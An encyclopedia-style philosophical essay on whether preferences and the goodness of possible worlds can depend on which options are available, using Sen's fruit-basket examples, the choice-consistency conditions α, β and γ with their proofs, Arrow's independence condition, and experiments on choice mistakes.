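# Option-Dependent Preferences over Possible Worlds

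## What it means for a ranking of worlds to depend on the options

Decision theory and ethics both use rankings of the ways things could turn out, such as a person's order of preference or an ordering by goodness. These rankings are usually assumed not to depend on the options, so that one can compare A with B on their merits, then find out what is available and choose whatever ranks highest. A preference between A and B is menu-dependent, or option-dependent, if it can change when a third possibility is added to or removed from the options, even though A and B themselves stay the same. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person could have such preferences, and about whether the goodness of worlds could depend on the options in the same way.

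### Worlds, menus and choices

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including every person, meal and conversation in its whole history. In practice, people mostly rank outcomes, which include only the features of a world that a given theory counts as relevant to the choice. "The guest eats a mango" is an outcome, and a vast number of worlds fit it. The difference between worlds and outcomes can matter, since a complete history might already include the fact that other things were on offer, but the basic definitions are the same for both.

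A menu is the set of worlds or outcomes available in a given choice. A choice function C is a rule that gives, for each menu S, the members of S that the agent may choose, written C(S). C(S) can have several members when the best options are tied. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, follow custom in assuming that it always has at least one. A preference is someone's judgment that one option, x, is at least as good as another, y. The preference is strict if y is not also at least as good as x. In the textbook account of how preference and choice are linked, the agent may choose from any menu exactly those options that are at least as good as everything else on it, so one ranking determines what the agent may choose from every menu.

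The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used baskets of fruit to put pressure on this picture. A polite guest likes mangoes more than apples. Her host holds out a basket with one mango and two apples, and she takes an apple, because it would be rude to take the last mango. Had there been two mangoes and two apples, she would have taken a mango. With m₁ and m₂ for the mangoes and a₁ and a₂ for the apples, her choice function runs:

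C({m₁, a₁, a₂}) = {a₁, a₂}

C({m₁, m₂, a₁, a₂}) = {m₁, m₂}

A fixed ranking allows choices to change with the menu. It predicts, for example, that someone who prefers mangoes will eat an apple when the mangoes have run out. The guest's case is different because m₁ is in both baskets, yet she may take it only from the fuller one. No single ranking can produce both lines by the textbook rule. If m₁ is at least as good as everything in the larger basket, it is also at least as good as everything in the smaller one, which contains nothing new, so she should be free to take it there too. Economists call the condition she violates contraction consistency, or property α, and it is one of several that relate choices from different menus.

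Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell from a choice function alone whether the guest is being inconsistent. We also need to know something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Given the guest's manners, her two choices are consistent.

### Choice, preference and goodness

The guest's behaviour does not imply that her preference between the baskets flips, and even if it does flip, it does not follow that the goodness of the worlds flips too. What an agent may choose, what she prefers, and how good the worlds are can each vary with the menu, so anyone making an argument on the subject has to specify which of the three it concerns.

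Bossert and Suzumura show how an agent's choices can vary with the menu while her ranking and her norm stay fixed. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. The agent removes the forbidden options and applies an ordinary, fixed ranking to the rest. Their example is Sen's simplest basket, where the choice is between a single apple and nothing, but the same method works for the mango version. Suppose the guest always ranks both mangoes above both apples, and her norm contains one pair, which forbids m₁ when the menu is {m₁, a₁, a₂}. From this smaller basket she may take either apple. In the larger basket nothing is forbidden, so she takes a mango. This reproduces her choice function exactly without any change in her ranking.

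The same construction works if the fixed ranking orders worlds by goodness. Suppose a world in which the guest eats a mango is slightly better than one in which she eats an apple, because she enjoys it more and nobody else wanted it. That can be true whichever basket the host offers. Etiquette still forbids her to take the mango from one basket and allows her to take it from the other. So what one may choose can depend on the menu even though the goodness of the worlds does not.

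This result is weaker than it may seem, because Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what a norm may forbid, though they do not suggest that every such norm would be desirable. A fixed ranking can accommodate any choice function if the norm forbids everything the agent does not choose from each menu and she is indifferent among all options. The construction proves that choice can vary without preference varying, but not that the guest's preference is in fact fixed.

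Two guests could take the same fruit from the same baskets but differ in whether their preferences depend on the menu. The first wants the last mango but leaves it out of politeness. The second has taken her manners to heart, and when there is only one mango, she would rather have an apple. Only the second guest's preference is menu-dependent, so describing it requires a separate ranking for each menu. Her preference is menu-dependent if there are two menus, both containing x and y, such that she ranks x and y differently relative to each. Both menus must contain both options because otherwise there would be no comparison between x and y that could change.

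Adding an option can also change which of the other options a person chooses by giving them new information, and this is easy to mistake for a change in preference. The forum discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives an example. A person may take either a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2 or a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. Prime numbers above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often, so the second bet seems to have at most a one in four chance of winning, and the safe £10 is the better choice. Then a third option is added, a £20 bet that 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. The person suspects, correctly, that this is true, which would make the smallest prime factor 71, and so switches to the £30 bet.

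One participant in that discussion replied that the added option merely taught the person something. If she sees all three bets and the third is then removed, she will stick with the £30 bet. Her preferences at any fixed state of knowledge do not depend on the menu. The polite guest, by contrast, goes back to the apple if someone removes the second mango from the basket, even though she has forgotten nothing. Removing the added option is therefore a useful test of whether someone's choice depends on the current menu or on what she learned from an earlier one.

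The boldest of the three ideas is that goodness itself depends on the available options. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Toby Handfield gives the example of a gourmand enjoying a fine meal. The value of that state of affairs might lie wholly in the tastes, pleasures and digestion that make it up, or it might depend partly on something outside it, such as which other meals the gourmand could have had. To express the second view, Handfield treats "better than" as a relation among two outcomes and a set of alternatives, so that x is better than y given the feasible set q, but y might be better than x given another set. This is a claim about value, and it would hold even if the available options had no effect on anyone's tastes or manners.

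The goodness of options could also vary with the menu without affecting what people choose. Suppose x is the best option on every menu that includes it, but the order of y and z below it depends on what else is on the menu. Someone who always chooses the best option will choose x from each of these menus, so those choices won't reveal that the order of y and z changes.

### Framing, changing tastes, choosers and the option chosen

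Framing is one of several kinds of dependence that look like menu-dependence but are not. In framing, the menu stays the same and only its presentation changes. The host might list the apples first, or say "one mango left" instead of "a mango and two apples". Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model this by letting choice depend on both a set of alternatives A and a frame f. They define a frame as information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives, so a choice that changes with the frame is a lapse in rationality by definition. No such definition applies to the second mango, because the dispute is about whether its presence is relevant to a rational assessment of the other fruit.

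Change of taste over time is easier to distinguish from dependence on the options. A guest who tires of mangoes over the summer ranks the fruit differently in September than in June, but on any given day her ranking may be the same whatever is in the basket. However, real menus are offered at different times, so it can be unclear from a person's behaviour whether a new option or the passage of time changed their choice.

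Preference can also depend on who does the choosing. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people may care about the process of choice, including who chooses, as well as its result. Suppose the host takes the last mango from the basket and puts it on the guest's plate, and the guest is delighted. The menu has not changed, and she ends up with the fruit she would have declined to take, so her objection was to taking it herself. Many real cases combine both kinds of dependence, as this one does, since the guest objects only when she is the one choosing and the mango is the last one.

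Finally, what is permitted might depend on which option the agent chooses. Philosophers call this normative variance. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Jack Spencer says it occurs when, with the menu held fixed, the set of permissible options would be different had the agent chosen differently. His central case is a choice between creating a person, Joy, who would be happy, and creating nobody. Spencer holds that if one creates nobody, that choice is permissible, but if one creates Joy, creating nobody would have been impermissible. Many philosophers reject that verdict, but even if it is right, what is permissible changes while the menu stays the same.

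In debates like this one, "actualism" is the view that only the interests of people who actually exist count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) covers a separate debate, in which "actualism" is a view about what an agent's options are. On that view, we should judge an act by what the agent would in fact do afterwards, not by the best she could do.

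### Two answers

On one view, the ranking of worlds is fixed independently of the options, which determine only how high in the ranking one can reach. A world's merits, on this view, are facts about that world, and it is hard to see how the mere availability of some other world, which never comes about, could change them. On the opposing view, what matters about a world, as something to choose, includes what one passed up to get it. Whether an act was greedy, wasteful or unfair often depends on what else the agent could have done, and a ranking fixed in advance may be unable to reflect that.

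Neither answer is a view about transitivity, the principle that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z, though the two issues are often confused. Muñoz (2022) reports in *Sources of transitivity* that the leading explanation in ethics of why "better than" should be transitive is that values do not change with context. He argues that this cannot be the whole explanation, because unchanging values with several dimensions can still produce a cycle. Handfield gives an example with an invented word. One person is "more ertnog" than another if she is taller by at least two inches or, when their heights differ by less than that, if she is heavier. Suppose three people are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 200, 180 and 160 pounds. The shortest is more ertnog than the middle one, the middle one more than the tallest, and the tallest more than the shortest. Each comparison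 depends only on the two people compared, so adding a fourth person would change none of them. A ranking can also differ from menu to menu and still be transitive within each, so a proof that betterness is transitive within every menu would not settle whether it depends on the menu.

A reversal would count in favour of menu-dependence if other explanations for it could be ruled out. The chooser, her information and the description of the options would all have to stay the same, and the reversal would have to be in the ranking itself rather than in a rule applied to a fixed ranking. The fruit basket by itself does not meet this standard, since a fixed taste for mangoes and a rule of etiquette explain it just as well. To test the claim about goodness, one might consider a bystander who has no choice to make and no manners to observe. If she too has reason to rank two worlds differently on learning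 that a third was available, etiquette cannot be the explanation.

A defender of the fixed ranking can try to explain away such reversals case by case, by pointing to a hidden norm, a piece of news, or a difference between the worlds that the description left out. A more ambitious strategy is to show that menu-dependent rankings fail to guide choice as rankings should. An agent with such rankings might make a series of choices, each acceptable to her at the time, and end up worse off by her own standards. She might also be unable to reuse a comparison from one decision in the next. Handfield, discussing an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin, imagines someone who has found apples better than bananas and bananas better than carrots, and must then compare apples with carrots when the available options have changed. If betterness depends on the menu, her earlier findings do not settle how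 apples compare with carrots. Handfield thinks this loss is smaller than Temkin does. As long as the ranking is transitive within each menu, at least one option on it will be no worse than any other, so betterness can still guide her choice, though she may have to repeat her comparisons whenever the menu changes.

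## Consistency across menus, and the direct case for a fixed ranking

If an agent applies one ranking to every menu, its choices from different menus will satisfy a few short conditions that relate them. Economists have worked out exactly what these conditions are, so they can tell from a choice function whether a single ranking could have produced it. One way to argue for a fixed ranking is to argue that any reasonable agent must satisfy these conditions.

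### Three conditions on choice

Contraction consistency, or property α, covers menus that shrink. If the agent may choose x from a menu T, she may also choose x from any smaller menu S that still contains it:

α: if S ⊆ T, x ∈ S and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S)

Comparisons of speed are consistent across menus. If the fastest runner in Britain lives in Leeds, she is also the fastest runner in Leeds. The polite guest's choices lack this consistency, since she may take m₁ from the fuller basket but not from the smaller one.

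Property β covers ties on menus that grow. If the agent may choose either x or y from S, then from a larger menu T she may choose both of them or neither:

β: if S ⊆ T, x ∈ C(S), y ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then y ∈ C(T)

If two runners tie for fastest in Leeds, then either both are the fastest in Britain or neither is. The guest's two baskets pass this test, since she may take either apple from the smaller basket and neither from the larger. For a failure of β, take the traveller described by Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, who is choosing between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea:

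C({Amsterdam, Brussels}) = {Amsterdam}

C({Brussels, Korea}) = {Brussels, Korea}

C({Amsterdam, Korea}) = {Amsterdam, Korea}

C({Amsterdam, Brussels, Korea}) = {Amsterdam, Korea}

A person may choose either Brussels or Korea when those are her only options. If Amsterdam is added, she may still choose Korea but no longer Brussels. Perhaps she prefers Amsterdam to Brussels and finds Korea too different from either to compare.

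Expansion consistency, or property γ, covers menus that merge. If the agent may choose x from S and may also choose x from T, she may choose x from the two combined:

γ: C(S) ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S ∪ T)

A runner who is the fastest in her school and in her club is the fastest in both together. The traveller satisfies γ, but someone torn between two rankings may not. Suppose a woman is looking at three flats, one small and cheap, one large and expensive, and one in the middle on both counts. She cannot decide whether size or price matters more, so she counts a flat as acceptable if it comes top on either. The middle flat is acceptable against the small one alone because it is bigger, and against the large one alone because it is cheaper. When all three are available, it comes second on both counts, so it is not acceptable. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*,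 uses a chooser with this structure to show that someone can satisfy α even though no single relation underlies her choices.

### One relation, and one ordering

Economists care about these conditions because of two classical theorems. Both concern finite menus and assume that the choice function covers every menu one can form from a given set of options.

By the first theorem, a choice function satisfies α and γ if and only if a single relation R generates its choices from every menu. Here xRy means that x is at least as good as y, and R generates the choices from a menu if the agent may choose exactly those options that bear R to everything on that menu.

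To prove this, let xRy, read as "x is at least as good as y", mean that the agent may choose x from {x, y}. If she may choose x from a menu S, then by α she may also choose x from {x, y} for every y in S, so x is at least as good as everything in S. Conversely, if x is at least as good as everything in S, she may choose x from each of the pairs {x, y}. The union of these pairs is S, so by γ she may choose x from S. For the other direction, suppose one relation governs all her choices. An option at least as good as everything in T is at least as good as everything in any subset of T, which gives α. An option at least as good as everything in S and everything in T is at least as good as everything in their union, which gives γ.

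Such a relation may be a poor ranking. The traveller's R puts Amsterdam strictly above Brussels and ranks Korea level with both, which is impossible if "level" means equally good. By the other theorem, a choice function satisfies α and β if and only if the relation that generates it is transitive, which rules out such cases, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair.

The proof defines R from pairs as before. R is complete because the agent may always choose at least one option from a pair. To show that R is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. If she may choose y from this menu, then by α she may choose y from {x, y}. She may also choose x from that pair, so by β she may choose x from all three. If she may choose z from the three, the same reasoning applied to {y, z} shows that she may choose y, and therefore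 x. She may choose at least one of the three, so in every case she may choose x. By α she may then choose x from {x, z}, so x is at least as good as z.

We must still show that R governs the larger menus. By α, anything she may choose from S is at least as good as everything else in S. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in S, and let y be any option she may choose from S. By α, she may choose y from {x, y}. She may also choose x from that pair, so by β she may choose x from S too. Now suppose instead that a complete and transitive ordering governs her choices. Then α follows as before. Two options that she may both choose from one menu must be equally good, so if one is among the best on a larger menu that contains both, the other is too, which gives β.

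A failure of β is therefore weak evidence of menu-dependence. The traveller compares any two places in the same way whatever else is on offer, and only the completeness or transitivity of her ranking is in doubt. Some philosophers would still call her choices dependent on the options. Stewart discusses a principle of "choice-set-independence", which says that if x is permissible on some menu and y is available there but impermissible, then y is impermissible whenever x is available. It is equivalent to choice by one complete and transitive ordering. The traveller violates it because Korea is permissible and Brussels is not when Amsterdam is available, but both are permissible when it isn't. Her preferences need not change between these menus, though, so they need not be menu-dependent as defined.

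Conversely, a consistent ranking of options based on choices between pairs can fail to predict choices from larger menus. Schenone imagines a shopper whose choices between pairs rank apples first, bananas and kiwis tied for second, and dates last. But when the shop has all four, she may choose apples or dates. Choosing dates there violates α, because she would not choose dates if apples were the only alternative.

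### Arrow's condition

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" sometimes refers to α or a similar condition. In the theory of voting and social choice, it refers to a different condition, which Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no rule for combining people's preferences into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Arrow's condition requires that when a planner chooses from a menu for a group, the choice does not depend on the members' preferences about alternatives outside the menu.

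Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Arrow made a second, unstated assumption, which they call menu independence. If everyone's preferences stay the same, removing alternatives from the menu must not change how the planner ranks the ones that remain. Arrow's condition covers a different case, in which the menu stays the same but people's preferences about things that are not on it change. Only menu independence bears on whether a ranking of worlds should depend on the options.

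A rule can satisfy either condition without the other, as in this example. Suppose a planner must rank policies x, y and z for three people. The following numbers measure how much each person likes each policy, from 0 for their least favorite to 1 for their favorite.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cath | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One of the rules that Peitler and Schlag derive rescales each person's numbers to run from 0 for the worst policy on the current menu to 1 for the best, and then adds them up. When only x and y are available, Ann and Bob each give x a 1 and y a 0, Cath does the reverse, and x wins by 2 to 1. When z is also available, the numbers are those in the table, and y wins by 2.8 to 2. Adding z reverses the ranking of x and y, even though nobody's tastes have changed and z scores 0. The rule therefore violates menu independence, and the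 planner's choices violate α. The rule still satisfies Arrow's condition, because it uses only people's numbers for the policies on the menu.

Their other rule rescales against every possible alternative, available or not. The planner then ranks y above x whether or not z is on the menu, so menu independence holds. But the rule violates Arrow's condition. If Ann and Bob came to think z at least as good as y, their scores for y would fall to 0 and x would overtake y, even on a menu without z.

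The case for relaxing Arrow's condition is different from the case for letting rankings vary with the menu. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce (2021) in which four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth child dies under x and recovers from a fatal illness under y. If the planner could consult how the four children rank outcomes in which they themselves die, she would see how little one more toy matters to them. This is a reason to use more information about people's preferences, but the planner could use that information to construct one ranking for all menus.

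### A ranking for every menu

Someone who rejects α can say that each menu has its own ranking. But if nothing connects these rankings, the view is compatible with any choices at all. Stewart points out that, for any choice function, we can rank each menu by putting the options the agent may choose in a tie at the top and all the others in a tie at the bottom. Each of these rankings is complete and transitive, and together they reproduce the choice function. Even a person who picks fruit by rolling dice would count as consistent. Bossert and Suzumura's unrestricted norms had the same defect.

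This problem affects the bare claim that rankings vary with the menu more than it affects particular theories. The rule "Leave the last piece of fruit for someone else" lets us predict how the guest will rank the contents of any basket, and her behaviour could refute the prediction. But a theorist who only infers the rankings from the choices has explained nothing. Stewart asks what principles connect the rankings for different menus.

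One answer is to require the rankings to be nested. If menu S is part of menu T, and x and y are both in S, then x must be at least as good as y relative to S whenever it is at least as good relative to T. Shrinking the menu can turn a strict preference into a tie, but it cannot reverse the preference. The woman looking for a flat has nested rankings. She ranks the middling flat below the small one relative to all three flats, and ranks the two equally relative to that pair alone.

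A choice function satisfies α if and only if a nested family of transitive rankings generates it. Suppose first that the rankings are nested and the agent may choose x from T. Then x is at least as good as everything in T relative to T. By nestedness, x is also at least as good as everything in any smaller menu contained in T that includes x, relative to that menu, so the agent may choose x there too. Now suppose instead that α holds. For each menu, let the options the agent may choose be at least as good as everything on it, and leave the rest unranked against one another. These rankings are transitive and generate the choice function, and α makes them nested.

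The rankings in this construction are incomplete. If every menu's ranking must also be complete, α is no longer enough. Suppose an agent may choose a or x from {a, x, y}, b or y from {b, x, y}, a or b from all four options, and any option from every other menu. Her choices satisfy α. But complete rankings would have to put x strictly above y relative to {a, x, y}, and y strictly above x relative to {b, x, y}. By nestedness, both would also have to hold relative to the full menu, which is a contradiction.

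So nestedness solves the triviality problem, but it does so by ruling out every choice pattern that breaks α, including the polite guest's. It allows menu-dependence only where a tie may become a strict preference as the menu grows. Someone who thinks the guest really, and rightly, comes to prefer the apple needs another principle to connect the guest's rankings across menus.

Path independence, the condition that gives Stewart's paper its title, restricts choices themselves. It says that the agent may divide a menu in any way she likes, draw up a shortlist from each part, and choose from the combined shortlists, and she will always be left with the same permissible options:

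C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

This condition is equivalent to α together with Aizerman's axiom, which says that removing impermissible options never makes another one permissible. It is also equivalent to having a fixed set of complete and transitive orderings and choosing whatever is best on at least one of them. The woman looking for a flat chooses this way, using one fixed ranking by size and another by price, although no single relation generates her choices. Her violation of γ therefore does not show that her rankings change with the menu, and α is a better test of whether they do.

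Stewart argues that the order in which one considers the options is ethically arbitrary, and that whoever controls the order can manipulate someone whose choice depends on it. He also shows that path independence, though a weak condition, is enough to produce a version of the mere addition paradox, a puzzle about adding people to a population. The guest violates path independence. Suppose she first considers {m₁, a₁, a₂} and shortlists the apples, because m₁ is the only mango there. She then adds m₂, finds that it is the only mango on her list, and takes an apple. If she had considered the whole basket at once, she would have taken a mango.

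But the guest can easily avoid this mistake. Her rule is about the last mango in the basket, and m₁ is not the last mango just because she has not yet thought about m₂. Her menu includes the fruit she has not yet considered. If she keeps this in mind, the order in which she inspects the fruit makes no difference. The case is different if the host actually takes fruit away between her decisions, because she then faces a real sequence of menus.

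### Arguments for fixing the ranking in advance

One possible reason to accept α is that it is part of what consistency means, so that violating it is irrational whatever the agent's aims. Sen rejected this, arguing that acts of choice are not statements and cannot contradict each other by themselves. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, distinguishes two claims in Sen's paper. The first is that every formal condition on choice has exceptions. The second is that a formal condition binds an agent only given some assumptions about what she prefers. The second could be true even if the first is false, because a condition might hold without exception once the right assumptions are in place.

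Baccelli tests this on Sen's own cases. Sen imagines a man who fasts when he could eat well, but who eats a little when the only choice is between a little food and none. His choices break α. On Baccelli's reading, the man wants fasting to be his own decision, so he is really ranking the menus, and he prefers the one with the good meal. His choices between menus satisfy α. Baccelli therefore doubts that α has true exceptions, but he thinks the case strengthens Sen's claim about preference, because we have to know what the man wants before we can say what he is choosing between.

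If that is right, α cannot serve as a neutral starting point in arguing for a fixed ranking. It applies only once we have described the options in a way that captures everything the agent cares about, and part of the dispute is whether that description may mention the rest of the menu. Defenders of a fixed ranking therefore need arguments that do not start from α.

The most familiar argument for a fixed ranking starts from the premise that how good a world is depends only on what that world is like. Whether x is better than y depends only on how good each is. Adding a third world to the menu changes neither x nor y, so x cannot be better than y on one menu and worse on another. Larry Temkin calls the idea behind the first premise the internal aspects view of goodness. He contrasts it with an essentially comparative view, on which the factors that matter in judging an outcome, or how much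 they matter, can depend on what it is compared with.

The internal aspects view fits much of how people think about value. A historian who wants to know how bad a famine was will study deaths, hunger and lost livelihoods. She needs to know what else the government could have done only when she assigns blame. But someone who believes in menu-dependent goodness will think that the premise that a world's value depends only on its own features nearly restates the conclusion. He will also think of cases where badness and blame seem harder to separate. If one village starved while another ate well, the famine may have been bad partly because it was unfair, and its unfairness may depend on whether anyone could have shared the food.

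Rejecting the internal aspects view does not by itself establish menu-dependence. Handfield's "ertnog" relation is essentially comparative, since whether height or weight decides depends on which two people are compared, yet it does not vary with the menu. Temkin's comparative view threatens the transitivity of betterness even if third options never matter. Menu-dependence requires the further claim that the relevant comparison is with everything available, and that claim needs its own argument.

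A different argument concerns reasons for choosing and would apply to preference as well as goodness. A reason to choose x over y must be a difference between them. If z is available, it is available whichever of the two the agent chooses, so its availability is not a difference between them and cannot be a reason to favour either over the other.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because something can be present whichever option a person takes and still affect the options differently. Rain falls on a town whether a commuter walks or takes the bus, but it is a good reason to take the bus. Likewise, the second mango is in the basket whether the guest takes m₁ or an apple, but it affects only whether taking m₁ would be rude. Defenders of a fixed ranking can answer that rain changes what would happen, because the commuter who walks gets wet. The second mango doesn't change the fruit in the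 guest's hand, only whether she has taken the last one. So the argument from irrelevance depends on whether having taken the last mango counts as a feature of what she chose, and the fact that z went unchosen does not settle that.

People also rank worlds that nobody is choosing between. They can judge, for example, whether it would have been better if the Black Death had never reached Europe, or whether the eighteenth century was better than the seventeenth. These look like ordinary judgments of better and worse. If betterness held only relative to a menu, they should be incomplete, as "taller than" is incomplete until we say than whom. But they make sense even though no one faces a menu, so betterness does not require one.

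A believer in menu-relative goodness could reply that a comparison supplies its own menu, the two things compared. This preserves the judgments about the past, but it also gives us a ranking of pairs that holds whatever anyone can choose, which is most of what the defender of a fixed ranking wanted. He must then explain why that ranking no longer applies when there is a third option. He can do so without contradiction, as Schenone's shopper shows, since her ordering of pairs was flawless but did not determine her choice from all four fruits. But the shopper's choice looks like a mistake, and he would have to explain why his own cases are different.

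He could also say that speakers have a wider set of alternatives in mind without mentioning it. Two historians who disagreed about the centuries might then find that they had only been assuming different alternatives, but such disagreements don't usually turn out that way. Or he could accept that the goodness of worlds is fixed and claim only that what one should prefer or choose varies with the menu. The argument would then have succeeded against menu-dependent goodness, but it would not apply to the polite guest, who is choosing a piece of fruit rather than judging history.

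### Whether people accept contraction consistency

Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that people violate α in predictable ways. Katsimpokis describes three of these effects. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when the menu also contains a similar but inferior one. In the compromise effect, they choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes. In the similarity effect, they choose an option more often when both alternatives are dissimilar to it than when one is similar and the other dissimilar.

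The attraction effect has appeared inconsistently outside the conditions in which researchers first found it. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that it may be limited to products described entirely in numbers. In their studies it did not usually appear when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. These results give reason to doubt that the effect often changes what people buy, but for α as a norm, it matters more whether people who violate it think they have made a mistake.

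Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment to find out. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The subjects first considered a series of rules, in which coloured circles stood for lotteries paying from $0 to $30. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves, and the decision could affect their earnings. One rule was a version of α for people who pick a single option. If you choose p from {p, q, r}, the rule selects p for you from {p, q}. To detect subjects who would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse, which would select q from the pair. 83% of subjects accepted the original rule, and 12% accepted the reversed one.

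The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, some of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. For this rule, they used three attraction-effect problems and one compromise-effect problem. In one of these problems, the smaller menu offered a choice between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. The larger menu added a 20% chance of $7, which is plainly worse than the same chance of $10. Someone who chooses the $6 lottery from the smaller menu and the $10 lottery from the larger one breaks α. Of the subjects who had adopted the rule, 38% broke it at least once.

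Finally, each subject saw her violations next to the rule she had adopted. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. There were 63 violations of this rule by people who had adopted it, with the following results:

| What the subject did | Number of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 49 |
| Left the inconsistency in place | 12 |
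| Dropped the rule | 1 |
| Changed the choices but remained inconsistent | 1 |

By contrast, subjects who had adopted the reversed rule and then broken it dropped the rule in 43% of cases and changed their lottery choices to fit it in 14%. So the revisions do not come only from a general wish to obey any rule one has adopted. In another version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 41 of 65 violations, left 23 as they were, and never dropped the rule.

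Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people that focused on contraction consistency. They again found that people want to follow the standard axioms of choice. But they found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms in the original study, contraction consistency and transitivity. Contraction consistency therefore has better support from experiments of this kind than most of the other axioms.

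How many people accept or break a norm does not determine whether it is correct. But a study like this can show whether people still stand by a choice once they see that it conflicts with a principle they like, which is some evidence about which of the two they have better reason to keep. The evidence is imperfect, because some people who revise their choices may be deferring to a rule they do not fully understand. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of a different axiom with 500 people, those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

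The experiment's use of lotteries matters more. The instructions told subjects that when they judged the rules, "you should only be considering money payments". Adding an inferior lottery gives nobody a reason to prefer one of the other two. It doesn't make any choice rude, greedy or unfair, and subjects learn nothing from it because every prize and probability is already on the screen. Someone who believes that the guest is right to leave the last mango could therefore adopt the rule in this experiment, correct every violation, and see no conflict with that belief.

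## When a person's own preference shifts with the menu

Some new options, unlike an inferior lottery, give a person a reason to change her mind. She may learn something from a new option, find that it changes what choosing an old option would express, or be glad to have it. These reasons can apply even when nobody else's interests are at stake, and they affect her preferences in different ways.

### What people learn from the menu

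In one of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather accept than stay at home. When the acquaintance also offers cocaine as an alternative to tea, she decides to stay at home. Her choices violate α because she picks staying at home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

Bossert and Suzumura explain her behaviour with a single ranking of four outcomes. From best to worst, these are having tea in a house free of drugs, staying at home, having tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine herself. When he offers only tea, she does not know which kind of house it is, but she thinks the visit is worth the risk. Once he offers cocaine, she knows that people take it there. The offer changes her beliefs about what would happen if she accepted the tea, but not her ranking of the outcomes.

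Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss an older example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner who can have steak or fish orders the fish. When the waiter adds that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, the diner switches to steak, because he would not trust a mediocre restaurant to cook one and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that one can say what this diner cares about, the quality of his steak, without mentioning the menu, which one cannot do for the polite guest. Unlike her, he would stick to his new choice if the snails ran out.

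A voter who always picks the middle candidate is harder to classify. Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu have studied choosers who line up the options in a fixed order and take the median. Suppose five candidates stand at positions 1 to 5 from left to right, and the voter picks candidate 3. If 4 and 5 fall ill and withdraw, she picks candidate 2 even though 3 is still running, so she breaks α. If she knows little about policy and treats the spread of candidates as evidence of where sensible opinion lies, she has no reason to switch, because the illness of two politicians doesn't make their views less informative. If she switches anyway, she probably cares about something else, such as not siding with either extreme among the remaining candidates.

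Animals may also use the menu as evidence. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about an article in *Biology Letters*, explains that some animals whose choices seem to break the axioms may be following their best available strategy, because the presence or absence of an option is informative. A participant in *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* could think of no rational-seeming preference that breaks the axiom once the person has seen all the options. The polite guest and the man who fasts are both possible counterexamples.

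### What an act expresses

Protest can affect choices much as the guest's politeness does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a later model by Gaertner and Xu in which a person may refuse every option on a menu because she objects to how the menu came about. A reader might buy the government's newspaper when several are on sale, but buy nothing when the government has banned the rest. She knows what is in the paper in both cases, but buying it after the ban looks like going along with the ban. If the other papers came back, she would buy it again.

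Bossert and Suzumura would explain such cases by a norm and a fixed ranking, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey social norms. A guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. He seems to weigh rudeness against pleasure. A special norm could forbid him the pear and allow him the mango, but it would not be a norm of his society.

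It is more natural to score each fruit by how much the guest would enjoy it, and subtract something if it is the last of its kind. His ranking of the fruit then depends on what is in the basket, though his beliefs do not. This is better evidence of a menu-dependent preference than if he were only following a rule. But he is ranking pieces of fruit, and if a complete world already includes the rudeness of taking the last one, his ranking of worlds may stay the same when the basket changes.

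### Having the options

People may also value having options for its own sake, as a form of freedom or autonomy. Suppose a retired teacher would choose Lisbon from a list of ten cities. If an official assigned her to Lisbon instead, she might live in the same flat and see the same friends but could reasonably feel that she had lost something.

Let u(x) be the value she places on living in city x, and v(S) the value she places on choosing from the list S. Choosing x from S is then worth u(x) + v(S) to her. She gets v(S) whichever city she picks, so it cannot change how she ranks the cities, however large it is. It affects only which lists she prefers to choose from. She might pay to keep a city on the list that she will never pick. Someone can therefore care a great deal about freedom without having menu-dependent preferences.

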